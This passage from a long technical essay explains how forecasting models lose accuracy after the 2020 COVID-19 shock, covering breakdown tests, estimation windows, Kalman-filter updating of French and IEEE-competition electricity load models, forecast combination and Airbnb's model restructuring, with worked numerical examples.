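Matching days on $h$ removes the effect of a predictor shift directly. In the simplified country, days with $h = 10$ had an average load of 50 GW before the shock and 46 GW after it. The weather is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. If there is no such gap at any value of $h$, the change is a pure predictor shift.

The same idea divides a loss of accuracy into two parts. Let $\ell_0(x)$ and $\ell_1(x)$ be the model's average loss, for example its squared error, at predictor values $x$ before and after the shock, and let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the shares of days with those values. The decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) then amounts to

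$$\text{change in loss} = \underbrace{\sum_x \big(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\big)\,\ell_0(x)}_{\text{predictor shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_1(x)\,\big(\ell_1(x)-\ell_0(x)\big)}_{\text{changed outcome at given } x} .$$

For an illustration, suppose that there are only two kinds of day and that cold days are noisier.

| | Mild days ($h$ = 5) | Cold days ($h$ = 25) | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days before the shock | 50% | 50% | |
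| Share of days after the shock | 80% | 20% | |
| Old model's mean squared error before | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Old model's mean squared error after | 29 | 10 | 25.2 |

At the old errors, the new mix of days would have given an average error of $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5.0$. The milder weather therefore lowered the average error by 1.5, and the change in outcomes for given weather raised it by 20.2, for a net rise of 18.7.

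The split depends on which mix of days the forecaster uses as weights. With the old mix, the changed outcome accounts for only 13 of the 18.7, because the old model happens to be nearly right on cold days. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives one should name the mix.

Matching also requires that the same predictor values occur in both periods. If no Tuesday before the lockdown followed a Monday with load as low as on lockdown Mondays, the lockdown Tuesdays have no earlier match. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares losses only over a shared range of predictor values. It counts the moves from the old mix of predictor values to the shared range, and from there to the new mix, as predictor shift. The shared range shrinks as a model uses more predictors.

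The second term of the formula also includes any growth in the noise, so a forecaster who wants to know whether the dependence changed should compare average outcomes at matched values of the predictors, as well as average losses. Days matched on temperature and weekday still differ in how many people went to work, so "changed" here means changed given the predictors in the model.

A small average loss can also hide a large loss in part of the data, such as weekday mornings. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups with large losses, and has a domain expert decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter. The earlier estimate of expected deaths in Munich, based on how many patients the model flagged, was a crude way of matching on predicted risk.

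### The forecast breakdown test

All of these methods examine the dependence or the reasons for a loss. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test accuracy itself. Their test compares a model's loss on new data with its loss on its own training data. Casini (2021), in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference*, gives a compact statement. For each forecast, the surprise loss $SL_t$ is the loss minus the average loss in training. With $n$ forecasts,

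$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\sqrt{\hat J}} ,$$

where $\overline{SL}$ is the average surprise loss and $\hat J$ estimates its variance while allowing for errors that persist from day to day. A large positive $t$ means a forecast breakdown.

Suppose the mean squared error was 4 in training and is 6 over the next 60 days, and the daily squared errors have a standard deviation of 6. If the days were independent, $t$ would be $2/(6/\sqrt{60}) = 2.6$, clear evidence of a breakdown. If persistence in the squared errors triples the variance of their mean, $t$ is 1.5, below the 1.64 needed for a one-sided 5% test. The mean squared error can therefore be 50% higher for two months without the test ruling out chance.

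Giacomini and Rossi find that instability in the process that generates the data is a main cause of forecast breakdowns. They say that their test, unlike tests for structural breaks, remains valid when the predictors are unstable, and that it is better at detecting systematic errors from recurring breaks that the model ignores.

An overfitted model can also appear to have broken down, because its error is higher on new data than on its training data even when the dependence has not changed. For example, an ordinary regression with 20 parameters and 100 observations has a mean squared error of about 0.8 times the noise variance on its training data and about 1.2 times on new data, an increase of about 50%. The French load model overfits little because it was trained on more than seven years of daily data, but a large neural network may overfit a lot.

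### Breaks that cost nothing, and losses without a break

One might expect a breakdown whenever the dependence changes, and only then. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, argues that a break in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Her simplest examples use a model that always forecasts zero, while the outcome really equals a slope times a predictor, plus noise. The predictor averages zero. The model's expected squared error is

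$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_x^2 ,$$

the noise variance plus the squared slope times the predictor's variance. The table puts numbers to it and adds two forecasters who do use the predictor. One keeps the old slope of 1, and the other knows the current slope.

| | Noise variance | Slope | Predictor variance | Error, always forecasting zero | Error, slope kept at 1 | Error, current slope |
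|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Slope doubles | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Predictor varies more | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row the slope has doubled, but the zero forecast is exactly as accurate as before because the noise and the predictor's variance fell enough to compensate. In the third row the dependence has not changed, but the zero forecast's error has risen by 75%. A breakdown test would detect only the change in the third row, and a test of the slope would detect only the change in the second.

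The loss in the third row occurs only because the model leaves out the predictor. Every real model leaves something out, so such losses are common, but they are smaller in better models. The second row is more troubling for anyone who monitors only accuracy. A forecaster who keeps the old slope sees the error fall from 3 to 1.75 and has no reason to look further, although re-estimating the slope would reduce the error to 1.

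Some cases in the 2020 data resemble the second row. The RMSE of the French ARIMA model fell slightly in the first month of lockdown, although lockdown had clearly changed how load behaved. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) tracks a method for forecasting orders at an on-demand delivery company in one delivery area, through the first British lockdown and the strong, almost linear growth after it. The method's error, a variant of MAPE, fell from between 20% and 60% before COVID-19 to between 10% and 30% late in the sample. Because the method is built to adapt, this result doesn't show that an unchanged model would have stayed accurate, but it does show that a series can become easier to forecast after a break.

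Rossi makes the same point about comparisons between two models. Suppose the noise variance is 3, and one forecaster uses the true slope of 1 while the other predicts the average of the last 20 outcomes. When the predictor's variance is 1, the first forecaster's expected squared error is lower by 1.2. If the predictor's variance jumps to 4, the advantage becomes 4.2, although the slope and noise variance are the same. So a ranking of methods made in 2020 can differ from one made in 2019 even if the dependence did not change.

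### Test the parameters or the accuracy?

From these examples, Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecasts should test accuracy rather than parameters. She adds that the test should track accuracy through time, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a long-run average. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, yet a traditional test over the whole sample detects no bias (p = 0.81). When Rossi repeats the test in a moving window and compares the largest test statistic with a suitably raised threshold, she clearly rejects the hypothesis of no bias.

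Rossi acknowledges a drawback to her advice by citing Francis Diebold, who co-invented the standard test for comparing forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) says that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models. Rossi describes his concern as a loss of statistical power, so a researcher who wants to know whether a particular parameter changed may do better with a test of that parameter.

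The loss of power can be large. In the simplified country, the slope changes by 0.2 and the average outcome stays the same. Over eight weeks, with noise of 2 GW and cold varying by 5 degrees, the estimated change in slope is nearly four standard errors. The mean squared error rises from 4 to 5, but squared errors vary so much that this rise is only about one standard error over the same 56 days, so a test of accuracy would probably miss the break.

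A break too small to show up in the errors is often too small to matter, which is the best defence of Rossi's advice. But such a break can matter when conditions change again. In the second row of the table above, the zero forecast kept its accuracy because the predictor happened to vary less. If the predictor's variance returns to 1, the error rises from 4 to 5 without any further change in the slope. In electricity forecasting, a changed response to cold that added little error in April could add much more in January. A forecaster who had tested the slope in spring would have had months to prepare.

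Accuracy is the right thing to test when deciding whether to keep using a forecast, but the useful comparison is with a refitted model's accuracy on the same days, as in the crossed comparison, rather than with the old model's past accuracy. The parameters are more informative for deciding what to repair or whether the model might become inaccurate in another season, if there are enough varied data to estimate them.

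### Tests on data that span 2020

Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, applied a breakdown test to daily wholesale electricity prices in five European countries and at five American trading hubs, from January 2015 to May 2024. They ended the training period at various dates between the start of 2018 and the end of 2019, so no model was trained on pandemic data. For each training period, the test finds the date at which the average squared error changes most. It then takes the largest of these results. The models stay fixed because re-estimating them would soon bring the new regime into the training data and close the gap in error that the test is meant to detect.

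Prices have long memory, meaning that disturbances fade very slowly, so ordinary tests detect breaks too often. In simulations without any break, the standard version of the test falsely detected one in up to 11% of samples at a nominal 5% level, while Kreye and Sibbertsen's version did so in at most 7.1%.

The test found a breakdown in all five European series. It dated the breakdowns to between late July and late November 2021, when energy prices surged, and none to 2020.

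| Price series | Test statistic | 1% threshold | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 262.7 | 21.5 | 22 September 2021 |
| Germany | 248.0 | 16.3 | 22 September 2021 |
| Netherlands | 152.0 | 16.5 | 28 July 2021 |
| Norway | 127.3 | 34.2 | 26 November 2021 |
| France | 91.8 | 25.6 | 5 October 2021 |

In the United States, the test found breaks in 2021 at two hubs, one in New England and one in the PJM region, and none at two western hubs. Southern California had a break in the second half of 2020, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

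The lockdowns may still have harmed price forecasts. The test looks for a single break, and Kreye and Sibbertsen point out that it does not rule out others. Squared errors from the 2021 surge would far outweigh those from spring 2020. The result does suggest that, for models of electricity prices trained before 2020, the lockdowns were not the largest shock of the period.

A short shock can also mislead an accuracy test. Iacone and colleagues compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median forecast of quarterly growth in US nominal GDP, made before the quarter's figure came out, with a forecast that always assumed no growth. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors by its standard error.

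| Period | RMSE, survey | RMSE, no growth | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 |
| 2000 to third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 |

Adding three quarters of 2020 lowered the survey's error relative to the other forecast's from 22% to 16%. Yet the test statistic shrank from −7.27 to −1.92 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, where the threshold is ±2.03.

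If two forecasts differ in only one quarter out of $T$, by an amount $D$, the average difference is $D/T$. Its standard error is also about $D/T$, because that quarter supplies all the variation. The test statistic, which is the ratio of the two, is therefore close to 1 however large $D$ is. The breakdown test also divides an average by its standard error, so it can miss very large errors in a few lockdown weeks when the test period covers several years.

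Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such short periods out of the overall evaluation and testing them separately. In their simulations, one forecaster's information became eight times noisier in a single period out of 80. The Diebold–Mariano test detected this change in 3% of samples, no more often than it gives false alarms, while the Andrews test for short periods detected it in 67%. On the GDP data, the Andrews test also showed that the gap between the two forecasts had widened in 2020. One version of the test did not detect this widening because it used the 2020 quarters to estimate how errors normally behave.

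The survey kept its advantage in 2020, but its participants could read the news, so its success is not evidence about how an unchanged model would perform. *4Cast Lab* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It compares ten models of the monthly US unemployment rate on 185 months from April 2010 to August 2025. Cross-validation on the earlier data had selected linear models at all four forecast horizons, and in the test these were 9% to 35% worse than repeating the latest rate. Models that combine many decision trees beat that simple rule by up to 19% at a horizon of twelve months. However, the Diebold–Mariano p-values were between 0.16 and 0.35, and no test found a significant difference among the ten models. Fifteen years of monthly forecasts were not enough to establish which model was best, because one break dominated the errors and most of the difference between the models came from how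 each happened to respond to it.

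## How quickly can updating a model win its accuracy back?

A forecaster who concludes that the dependence has changed needs to estimate the new one, but the first weeks after a shock provide little data. The first month of the French lockdown, for example, had five Tuesdays. The years before it had hundreds, but most of those were normal working days. How fast accuracy returns depends on how an updating method combines the few new days with the many old ones.

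### How much old data to keep

Old data pull the estimates towards the old dependence and so bias the forecasts. New data have no such bias, but there are few of them, so estimates from new data alone are noisy. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, work out the balance for a regression with one break. If the estimation sample starts at date $m$, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

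$$\sigma^2\,(1 + B_m + E_m),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance after the break, $B_m$ is the squared bias from the pre-break data and $E_m$ is the error from estimating with a limited sample. Starting the sample earlier never lowers $B_m$, but it does lower $E_m$ if the old data were no noisier than the new. The usual advice is to discard everything before the break, but the best starting date may lie before it. Old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise grew at the break, because the old observations are then the more precise ones.

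Suppose a forecaster in the simplified country has seven days of data since the shock, with daily noise that has a standard deviation of 2 GW, and wants to estimate only the new average load. The mean of those seven days has an error variance of 4/7 = 0.57 GW². If the shock lowered load by 6 GW, adding one old day to the average biases it by 6/8 = 0.75 GW. The variance falls to 0.50, but the squared bias adds 0.56, so the expected squared error almost doubles. If the shock lowered load by only 1 GW, adding three old days reduces the expected squared error slightly, from 0.57 to 0.49. When the noise is the same in both periods, adding old days improves the average only if the shift is smaller than about one standard deviation of the noise.

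Old data are more useful for estimating the slope than the level. The true slope rose from 1.0 to 1.2, so keeping the old slope gives a squared error of 0.04 in that coefficient. In a spring with steady weather, when cold has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the formula for the standard error of a slope gives a variance of about $1/n$ for an estimate from $n$ new days. The old slope is then better than a new estimate for the first 25 days. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the new estimate is better from the fifth day. In a steady spring, the forecaster should therefore take the level from the new data at once and keep the old slope for almost a month. The methods that worked in France in 2020 similarly kept most of what the model had learned and changed only part of it.

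Pesaran and Timmermann's formulas assume that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date. Using yesterday's load as a predictor violates this assumption, because it contains yesterday's noise. For models that use past values, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that the best window also depends on the direction of the break and on which parameters it affects. In practice, forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the window that has forecast best on recent data, or averaging the forecasts from windows of several lengths. They expect averaging to work better when breaks are small. Their simulations also show that knowing the date of a break can help even when its size is unknown, which was roughly the situation in March 2020.

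### A controlled experiment with one level shift

Real shocks change the level, the weekly pattern and the noise together, which makes it hard to see how a particular method recovers. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) simulated a shock that changes only the level. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, then copied them and shifted each copy from a chosen month onward by three standard deviations of a typical series. They used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and repeated the experiment five times with new series.

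Seasonal naive, the simplest method, repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing, keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern and moves them part of the way towards each new observation. NHITS is a neural network that uses the last 18 months as input. MASE (mean absolute scaled error) is the forecast's MAE divided by the average error of the seasonal naive rule on the training data. The table gives the MASE without a shift and the amount each shift added.

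| Timing of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | +0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

One month after the shift, all three methods were far off. Six months after it, AutoETS had removed 90% of the added error, while the other two still had most of it. Seasonal naive recovers slowly because it forecasts by repeating the last year of data. Six months after the shift, half of that year is still at the old level, so 12 months of an 18-month forecast are wrong. One month after the shift, 17 are wrong. The added errors at six months and one month, 1.14 and 1.62, are in almost exactly that ratio. The method recovers completely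 after a year, when all the data it repeats come from after the shift.

NHITS recovers once the shift has left its 18-month input, though the estimate for a shift exactly 18 months back is uncertain (standard error 0.23). AutoETS recovers fastest, but its error stays slightly higher. Even a shift six years back raised its error by 0.07, or about 9%, probably because the method fits its smoothing weights to the whole history, and one large jump leads it to choose weights that react too strongly.

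This ranking applies to a clean shift in level with an unchanged seasonal pattern. The lockdowns also changed the weekly pattern, so exponential smoothing would have had to estimate a new value for each day of the week, with only one observation of each day per week.

### The Kalman filter, one step at a time

Obst and colleagues updated their French GAM with a Kalman filter, which revises a model's coefficients after every observation. They froze the curves the GAM had learned and gave each one a multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.9 on the temperature curve shrinks the whole response to temperature by a tenth. This leaves ten numbers to update for each half-hour of the day, instead of every coefficient of every curve.

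The filter assumes that load is the sum of the effects, each times its multiplier, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that each multiplier changes daily by a small random step with variance $Q$. It also tracks the uncertainty of each multiplier's current estimate as a variance $P$. For a single effect $f$ with estimated multiplier $\hat\theta$, one day's calculation is as follows.

1. The forecast is $\hat\theta f$.
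2. The load $y$ comes in, and the forecast error is $e = y - \hat\theta f$.
3. The multiplier moves to $\hat\theta + \dfrac{Pf}{Pf^2+\sigma^2}\,e$.
4. The variance moves to $P - \dfrac{P^2f^2}{Pf^2+\sigma^2} + Q$.

Suppose the effect is 50 GW, the multiplier is 1 and the noise variance is 1. The forecast is 50 GW, but the actual load is 46 GW. With $P = 0.0004$, the term $Pf^2$ equals 1, so the multiplier changes by $0.02/2 \times (-4) = -0.04$ to 0.96, and the next forecast for the same conditions is 48 GW. The filter treats half of the error as a change in the multiplier and half as noise.

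Now suppose the forecaster raises $P$ to 0.01 that morning to signal a possible break. Then $Pf^2$ is 25, the multiplier moves to 0.923, and the next forecast is about 46.2 GW. The higher variance makes the filter attribute almost all of the next error to the multiplier, but it doesn't indicate which way load will move.

The filter's response on later days depends on $Q$. If $Q$ is zero, $P$ shrinks with every observation and the filter reacts less and less. Starting from $P = 0.0004$, with load staying at 46 GW, the forecast is 48 GW after one day, 47.3 after two and still 46.5 after a week. A $Q$ of 0.0002 exactly replaces the variance lost each day, so the filter keeps halving the remaining error and its forecast is within 0.1 GW of the load after a week. But in quiet times the filter also passes half of each day's noise into the next forecast, which raises the RMSE by about 15% if the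 true multiplier never changes.

The French team set $Q$ to zero for the first kind of filter, and for the second they searched for the values of $Q$ that best explained the data up to August 2019. They ran each with and without a large one-off increase in variance on 16 March 2020. The table gives the MAPE of these filters and of the other updating methods in the study.

| Updating method | September to mid-March | First month of lockdown | Next seven weeks |
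|---|---|---|---|
| Daily refit of the multipliers, with less weight on older data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Same, with variance raised on 16 March | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ fitted to past data | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same, with variance raised on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
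| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted combination of all forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The unchanged GAM had errors of 1.39%, 4.83% and 3.12% in the three periods. In the first month the filter with $Q = 0$ did no better, with an error of 4.81%, despite updating every day. After more than seven years of data, its variances were so small that a month of large errors hardly moved the multipliers. Raising the variance once, on the right day, cut the error to 2.79%. The filter with a fitted $Q$ had an error of 3.66% without this adjustment, but its $Q$ was fitted to years in which demand had changed slowly.

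The two filters with a raised variance differ by less than 0.1 points, so the choice of $Q$ hardly mattered once the forecaster had marked the date. Before the lockdown, the filter with a fitted $Q$ was slightly more accurate than the unchanged GAM, so adapting did not reduce accuracy in quiet months.

A multiplier can only stretch or shrink a curve the model already has. If people start heating at a different outdoor temperature, the curve needs a new shape, which a multiplier can't provide. Obst and colleagues say this is why they also tried a method that adjusts every coefficient.

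### Fine-tuning and data from Italy

Fine-tuning moves the old coefficients towards the new data in 50 to 100 small steps. Every day, Obst and colleagues restarted from the pre-lockdown coefficients and used all the lockdown data so far. The number of steps plays the same role as the window length in refitting. As it increases from zero, the result moves from the old model towards one fitted only to the new data. If each step closes 5% of the remaining gap between a coefficient's current value and its best value on the new data, 50 steps close 92% of the original gap.

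In France, fine-tuning was about as accurate as the Kalman filters with a raised variance in the first month (2.78%) and slightly worse in the following weeks (1.80%). Fine-tuning does not always help. In a separate experiment, Sprangers and colleagues pretrained a small neural network on simulated series and then fine-tuned it for 300 steps on real ones. With only 16 quarters, 36 months or 28 days of history per series, fine-tuning made the forecasts 26% to 45% worse than those of the pretrained network. With the full history, it reduced the error on the same kinds of series by 9% to 13%. They suggest using held-out data to choose the number of steps, with zero as an option, but they did not test this, and a forecaster two weeks into a lockdown has hardly any data to hold out.

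Fine-tuning also needs data from the new regime, and there are none on the first day of a lockdown. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data. They fitted a similar GAM to Italian load from 2015 to 2019 and fine-tuned it on data from 28 February 2020. They then corrected each French coefficient by the change in the matching Italian one, multiplied by the ratio of French to Italian load, except for the time-of-year curve, which is specific to each country.

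On 16 and 17 March, the French model with the Italian correction had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unchanged GAM and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a fitted $Q$ and raised variance. The correction cut the unchanged model's error by a third before any French lockdown data existed, but two days are a very small test. Italian load recovered faster than French load in the second month, so the correction became wrong and the error rose to 6.09%, twice that of the unchanged GAM. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data as well was no better in the first month than fine-tuning on French data alone (2.81% against 2.78%) and slightly better afterwards (1.72% against 1.80%).

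Data borrowed from another country therefore help most in the first days. They are available only if that country went through the same shock a little earlier, and a forecaster in Italy had no such country in Europe.

### Combining forecasts

A forecaster in March 2020 could not know which updating method would turn out best. Obst and colleagues therefore averaged twelve forecasts, using an algorithm that adjusted each forecast's weight according to its recent accuracy. Forecasts that made sense only after the shock, such as those using Italian data, were added on 16 March with a weight of one twelfth each. The algorithm at first put much of the weight on the Italian correction and on the GAM that treats every day as a Saturday, then shifted it to the Kalman filters and the fine-tuned models as data accumulated.

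The combination had a MAPE of 2.54% in the first month and 1.49% in the next seven weeks. It reversed two-thirds of the unchanged GAM's rise in error in the first month and 94% in the following weeks. It was also more accurate than any single method in both periods.

In the first month, the combination's accuracy depended on the Saturday model, whose forecasts were too low. Without it, the combination was less accurate than several of its members. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest member forecasts. If the load is 46 GW and the available forecasts are 49 and 50, every weighting gives at least 49. If a forecast of 43 is added, equal weights on 43 and 49 give exactly 46. When nearly all methods err in the same direction, as they did in the first weeks of lockdown, a combination needs at least one that errs in the other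 direction. The Saturday model was no longer useful after mid-April, when the combination without it was slightly better (1.44%).

Obst and colleagues also chose both the date of the break and the Saturday model after seeing how demand had changed. A company forecasting in real time would have needed luck to make the same choices on the first day, so the first-month figures are closer to the best possible result than to a typical one.

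### The IEEE competition

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' report on the IEEE competition, which tested updating without hindsight. Entrants forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed city, which averaged 1.1 GW, for the 30 days from 18 January to 16 February 2021. The contest ran two months later, from 15 March to 13 April. Each day, entrants received the load up to 8 am and forecast all 24 hours of the following day before receiving the next batch of data. Of the 37 teams that entered this stage, 20 finished.

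The organisers ranked the teams by mean absolute error (MAE) and compared them with a simple rule that repeats the latest complete day of the same type. Only nine teams clearly beat this rule. The top five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the rule's, and the next four had errors lower by 10% or less. All the top teams used data from recent days, and most also used it to update their models.

The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, published results that show how much the updating itself contributed. They trained an autoregression (which uses only past load), a linear regression, a GAM and a small neural network on data up to 1 January 2020, then applied different updating settings to each. The table gives the MAE in MW. The first row covers the two months before the pandemic, and the others cover the competition period.

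| Setting | Autoregression | Linear | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, January–February 2020 | 27.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 20.6 |
| Unchanged, competition period | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ = 0 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Same, with variance raised on 1 March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Kalman filter, $Q$ fitted to data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
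| Same, with variance raised on 1 March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Kalman filter, one large $Q$ set from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Filter that also updates its variances | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The autoregression was the worst of the four models before the pandemic but the best a year later, with no model refitted. Its MAE of 14.6 MW equalled that of the ninth-placed team, while the unchanged GAM's 22.7 MW was much worse than the tenth-placed team's 15.4 MW. The autoregression's error had nearly halved since early 2020, which suggests that the competition month was easier to forecast. If so, the GAM lost more accuracy than the increase in its error from 19.3 to 22.7 MW indicates.

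De Vilmarest and Goude corrected every model, including those in the unchanged rows, based on its errors over the latest 24 available hours. This is similar to the ARIMA correction in the French study. During the competition period, the correction alone cut the unchanged neural network's error by 57%, which implies an error of about 39 MW without it.

With the best setting, updating halved the error of the linear model, from 22.8 to 11.2 MW, making it the most accurate single model. The linear model already contained the weather effects and had lost accuracy only because its coefficients were out of date. Updating barely improved the autoregression, whose error was 14.3 MW at best, because an autoregression follows the level of demand automatically but ignores the weather. Complete refitting was less successful. De Vilmarest and Goude retrained a random forest, which averages many decision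 trees, every day on all the data to date, and its error was 15.0 MW.

Raising the variance at the start of the pandemic, which had worked well in France, made three of the four models worse when $Q$ was zero. The timing of the tests probably explains the difference. A filter whose $Q$ is zero gives every day after the break the same weight, so by January 2021 its estimates averaged over the first lockdown, the reopening and the autumn. The test in France came straight after the break, when the filter had only one new regime to adapt to. Raising the variance once helps for the first few weeks, but later changes need a filter that keeps adapting.

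The most accurate setting used one large $Q$ for every coefficient, which the winners set from the 2020 data. VIKING, the method in the last row of the table, is nearly as accurate without such tuning. It treats the noise variance and $Q$ as unknown quantities that drift over time and estimates them together with the coefficients, so it can adapt faster after a run of large errors without being told the date of the shock. The winners could not have tied $Q$ to the strictness of local lockdown rules, because the competition rules prohibited outside data and the organisers kept the city secret.

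Part of the winners' advantage came from better temperature forecasts, not from updating after a shock. The organisers' temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.0 °C on average in 2020, worse than repeating the latest temperature available at the same hour (2.1 °C). De Vilmarest and Goude corrected the organisers' forecasts statistically and reduced the error to 1.7 °C.

Combining all 28 versions of their four models gave an MAE of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single version. The gain is only 3%, but it did not require knowing in advance which version would be best. Three of the top four teams combined forecasts. The third-placed entry, *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, fitted each type of model on eight windows between 28 and 1,123 days long, then selected and weighted the forecasts by recent accuracy. For 1 February 2021 it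 selected five models, including two fitted on about three years of data, one on seven months and one on less than three months. On the 60 days used for selection, the combination's error was about 10% lower than that of the best single model. The advantage on new days would be smaller, because the procedure chose the five models for their accuracy on those same 60 days.

### Human changes and a later re-run

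The winners' official score was 10.84 MW. It came from a larger pool of 72 models and a procedure that de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing during the contest. At the start of February they averaged in a forecast close to the organisers' simple rule, which made their results worse, and they removed it after two days. For 8 February they used only the model that had been most accurate over the previous week, then went back to combining models the next day. They calculate that their error would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept the first day's procedure throughout.

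The 3% difference over 30 days could be chance. But the changes were made in response to errors from the last week or two, and a model can be ahead by luck over so few days. De Vilmarest and Goude conclude that they should have relied on the combination, and that the month before the contest was a better guide than the latest weeks.

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, later tested a new method on the competition data. It also gives each effect a multiplier, but it treats the multiplier as a smooth curve over time and finds the best curves exactly, with linear algebra, instead of updating an approximation day by day. Its error was 10.5 MW with the winners' predictors and 9.9 MW with predictors and settings that Doumèche's team chose, which is 9% lower than the winning method's error. The paper gives these errors in gigawatts, but the unit must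 be megawatts because the city's average load is only 1.1 GW.

More than half of that improvement came from the choice of predictors and settings. The team also worked with published data, years after the contest, and had more time to develop its method than the entrants did. The 9.9 MW result is therefore evidence that the same information could have produced more accurate forecasts than anyone made in 2021, but it was not achieved in live forecasting.

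The competition also provides little evidence about how quickly models recover, because by January 2021 the entrants had ten months of data from after the break. Farrokhabadi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the methods would withstand a new change in demand, and that large combinations are expensive to run and maintain. The French study is still the better evidence for the first weeks after a shock, although it benefits from hindsight.

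### When refitting does not help

All these methods assume that the old model's structure can describe the new period once its coefficients are right. Katz's *How we knew COVID was over* shows what can happen when it cannot, using forecasts for thousands of destinations on Airbnb, the accommodation platform. Before 2020, the model grouped destinations in a fixed hierarchy and used data from those with long, stable histories to help forecast similar ones with little data. This works as long as similar destinations move together.

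After the first wave of COVID-19, bookings for some destinations recovered quickly while others stayed flat for several quarters. If one destination is back at 100% of its old bookings and another is at 40%, the group average is 70%. A model that pulls destinations with little data halfway towards that average would forecast the weaker one at 55% of its old bookings, which is 38% too high. Refitting updates the average but still pulls both destinations towards it, so the error remains however recent the data are.

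Airbnb first tried refitting its model. According to Katz, the estimates swung from quarter to quarter, and over the recovery period the error was about three times its pre-shock level, with no sign of settling as new data arrived. The team then changed the model's structure so that the estimates for each destination also used data from neighbouring destinations and from places recovering at a similar pace. On held-out recovery data, this cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting, leaving it at somewhat less than one and a half times its pre-shock level.

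Katz concludes from this that the forecaster should wait if the errors are within the model's normal range. Airbnb refitted too early when a large event filled one destination for a quarter, and the next two forecasts were too high because the model had taken the unusual quarter as the new level. If the coefficients have drifted but the process is the same, refitting is enough. If the errors stay in the same direction and new data do not help, the model's structure is probably wrong.

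The rule is harder to apply in the first weeks of a shock than in retrospect. The unchanged French GAM also kept missing in the same direction, yet new multipliers on its old curves removed most of the error. One-sided errors are a sign that something has changed, but the forecaster cannot tell whether a coefficient or the structure is outdated without trying an update and checking whether the errors shrink. That trial was slow at Airbnb, which measures its forecasts by the quarter. Katz describes his own company's model and gives no absolute error rates, so the threefold figure indicates how badly refitting can fail, not how often it does.

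## Should data from the shock be kept when a model is re-estimated?

In April 2020 a power company had no reason to discard the lockdown weeks, because they were its only data on the new regime. A year later the training data covered the shock and some of the calmer period after it, and anyone re-estimating a model had to decide whether a few extreme months should influence forecasts for calmer ones. Economists have debated this question most fully. Their series are monthly or quarterly, so each observation has more influence on the estimates, and the changes during the pandemic were enormous. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, report that US payroll employment fell by about 15% from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record for a single month. Real income rose by about 12% in the same month, partly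 because of government stimulus payments.

### How one month can outweigh thirty years

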